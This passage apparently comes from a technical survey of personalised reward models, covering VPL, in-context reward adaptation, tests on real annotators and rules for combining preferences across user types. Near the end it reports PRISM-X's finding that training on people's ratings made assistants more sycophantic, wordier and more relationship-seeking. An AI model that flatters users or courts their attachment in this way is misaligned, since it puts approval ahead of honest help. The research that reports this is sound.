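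Annotators comparing two long written answers spend most of their time reading, and they may spend longer on an answer because it is long or technical. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent deciding, but they didn't test the method on AI answers. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so researchers would have to collect new data.

### Inferring values from a few earlier choices

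A personalised reward model is trained to predict what one person wants from a few of that person's choices. Poddar and colleagues introduced an early example, variational preference learning (VPL), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). One network takes several labelled comparisons by a user and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the user's values. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. The networks don't have to be retrained for a new user, who only needs to supply some comparisons.

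*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared VPL with five other personalised reward models on three datasets with recurring users. Each method picked one of 64 candidate texts, and the researchers scored the chosen text by its word overlap with a reference text. VPL was the strongest of the reward models that split rewards into shared and personal parts, but a simpler ranking model matched it to within noise without any labelled comparisons from the user.

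Many tests of these methods don't involve real users' preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two widely used kinds of benchmark. One assigns users different dimensions of answer quality, and the other, PersonalLLM, simulates each user with a different mix of existing reward models. Both guarantee that users differ in ways a model can learn.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead give a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a person's earlier choices as part of its input. It then predicts the next choice. They tested versions with and without response times, on new people who resembled those in training and on new people who didn't:

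| Test of a GPT-2 model | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, similar to training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people, different from training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real people, similar to training, 16 earlier choices | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real people, different from training, 16 earlier choices | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most when the new people were unlike those in training. When the model had only four earlier choices from real people in this group, the gain shrank from 7.4 points to 2.4. The real data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. The model also received each person's rating of every snack, a kind of information that an AI assistant doesn't start with about its users.

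Sun and colleagues claim that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified transformer that averages a person's choices and converts the average into values with a fixed linear rule. For example, suppose there is one feature, and we count a choice for an option as 1 and a choice against it as −1. If the option's value to one person is 1, that person's average choice is 0.46. If its value to a second person is 4, the average is 0.96. A linear rule that is correct for the first person infers a value of about 2.1 for the second, while a nonlinear rule could infer 4. The proof is therefore compatible with Chidambaram and colleagues' result that enough varied choices by one person reveal that person's values.

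### Tests on real annotators

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test of personal reward models on real annotators' choices. The method starts with an existing reward model that represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, then learns one shared set of weights and a personal adjustment for each annotator. Setting all the adjustments to zero shows how much they contribute.

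The test used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. On held-out comparisons, the original reward model was 64.0% accurate and the new one was 67.0% accurate. Removing every personal adjustment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the improvement came from the shared weights. Results were similar for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons, and personal adjustments produced no reliable gain on PRISM either.

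The researchers also tried to adapt the model to 60 new annotators. After five comparisons from each, the personal adjustments lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With up to 50 comparisons from each, the adjusted model was never more accurate than the shared weights alone.

LoRe, an earlier personalised reward model, scored about 61% on the same test, below the original reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, which suggests that it had memorised them. Its creators had reported higher accuracies, but Eldagla and colleagues say their correspondence with the creators indicates that a data-processing bug affected those figures.

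A method that finds no personal differences might be bad at detecting them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with known values. A person's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another person's weights did. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences with this amount of data.

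This doesn't prove that annotators all want the same things. The planted preferences were directions in the reward model's existing representation of answers, while real differences may be weaker or depend on details that this representation leaves out. The result also depends on which answers are compared. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers of equal general quality that differ only in how well they suit a particular user, and finds that leading reward models struggle to choose between them. Personal preferences may therefore matter a lot for some answers but have little effect on accuracy across an ordinary dataset.

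*PRISM-X* tested whether people notice the difference in conversation. Two years after contributing to PRISM, 530 participants talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was a generic assistant, and the second was given a description of the user. The third was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and the fourth was trained on the same ratings with a learned description of each individual.

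Participants preferred both assistants trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the individual version was only slightly better than the pooled one. Tastes may have changed in two years, which would hurt the individual version most. The pooled assistant can also adapt to people indirectly, because different people ask different questions. Still, this result and the accuracy tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from training on a diverse group, and that modelling each individual has so far added little.

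### When a lasting bias looks like a value

Linking a person's choices to each other reveals what is consistent about that person, which may be a bias. Someone who is consistently misled by confident prose will look like someone who values it.

Suppose B is better than A by 0.5 for everyone, but half the users are swayed by A's style, as in the first section. Swayed users choose A 75% of the time, and the others choose it 38% of the time. A method that recovers both types perfectly will put A ahead by 1.10 for swayed users and B ahead by 0.5 for the rest. A single pooled score would put A ahead by 0.26 for everyone. Compared with pooling, personalisation therefore corrects the ranking for users who judge well but increases the error for users swayed by style.

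Collecting more choices from each person only increases the method's confidence in the wrong explanation. Response times don't help either if style affects the decision in the same way as value does, because users swayed by style then choose A faster, just as users who prefer A do.

*PRISM-X* found that training real assistants on people's ratings made them more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers warn that the traits could do harm over time. The assistant trained on pooled ratings changed in the same way, so inferring individual preferences wasn't the only cause.

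Separating annotators into types can still make a bias easier to find. If only some annotators favour long answers, a developer can examine that group and test whether they still prefer the same answers after an editor makes the lengths equal. But someone has to suspect the bias and decide that it isn't a value, and that decision is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann described.

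### Choosing an answer for a mixed population

A developer who knows the types still has to decide how to treat them. An and Du compare methods such as EM-DPO to moving from a single-winner election to one with several winners, or to a personalised system. An assistant that can identify a user's type can give low-income students the grant information and leave it out for others. But it may not know who is asking, and Shirali and colleagues note that a developer may want the same answer for everyone on questions of truth or safety.

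Suppose the grant information is worth 2 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the rest, compared with leaving it out. Common rules for combining the types disagree:

| Rule | What it compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | −0.4 with the information, 0 without | Leave it out |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1 with the information, 2 without | Include it |
| Highest minimum value | −1 with the information, 0 without | Leave it out |

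Comparisons don't provide enough data to apply the minimum-value rule, because they show only differences in value between answers. Adding 10 to the value of both answers for high-income users would leave every choice unchanged, but the minimum would then be 2 with the information and 0 without it, so the rule would include it. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a rule scores each answer using only that answer's value to each type, it must be a weighted average to avoid this problem. They favour equal weight for each person, but acknowledge that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

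Another way to avoid the problem is to use regret, which measures each answer against the best one for the same type. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine their separate assistants into one. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 in the opinion-poll test, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO, and 3.44 in the personality test, compared with 4.14. But the method calculates regret for inferred groups, and in the personality test it inferred four, although the simulation contained only three personalities. If it merges a small minority into a larger group, that minority gets no separate protection.

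Recovered types let a developer correct for an unrepresentative set of annotators. In the original college-aid example, the information was worth 10 to low-income students and −1 to everyone else. If only 5% of annotators had low incomes, its average value among annotators would be −0.45. A developer who knew both groups' values, and knew that 20% of users had low incomes, could reweight the groups and get the correct average of 1.2. The developer couldn't get that 20% from the comparisons and would need separate data on who uses the assistant.
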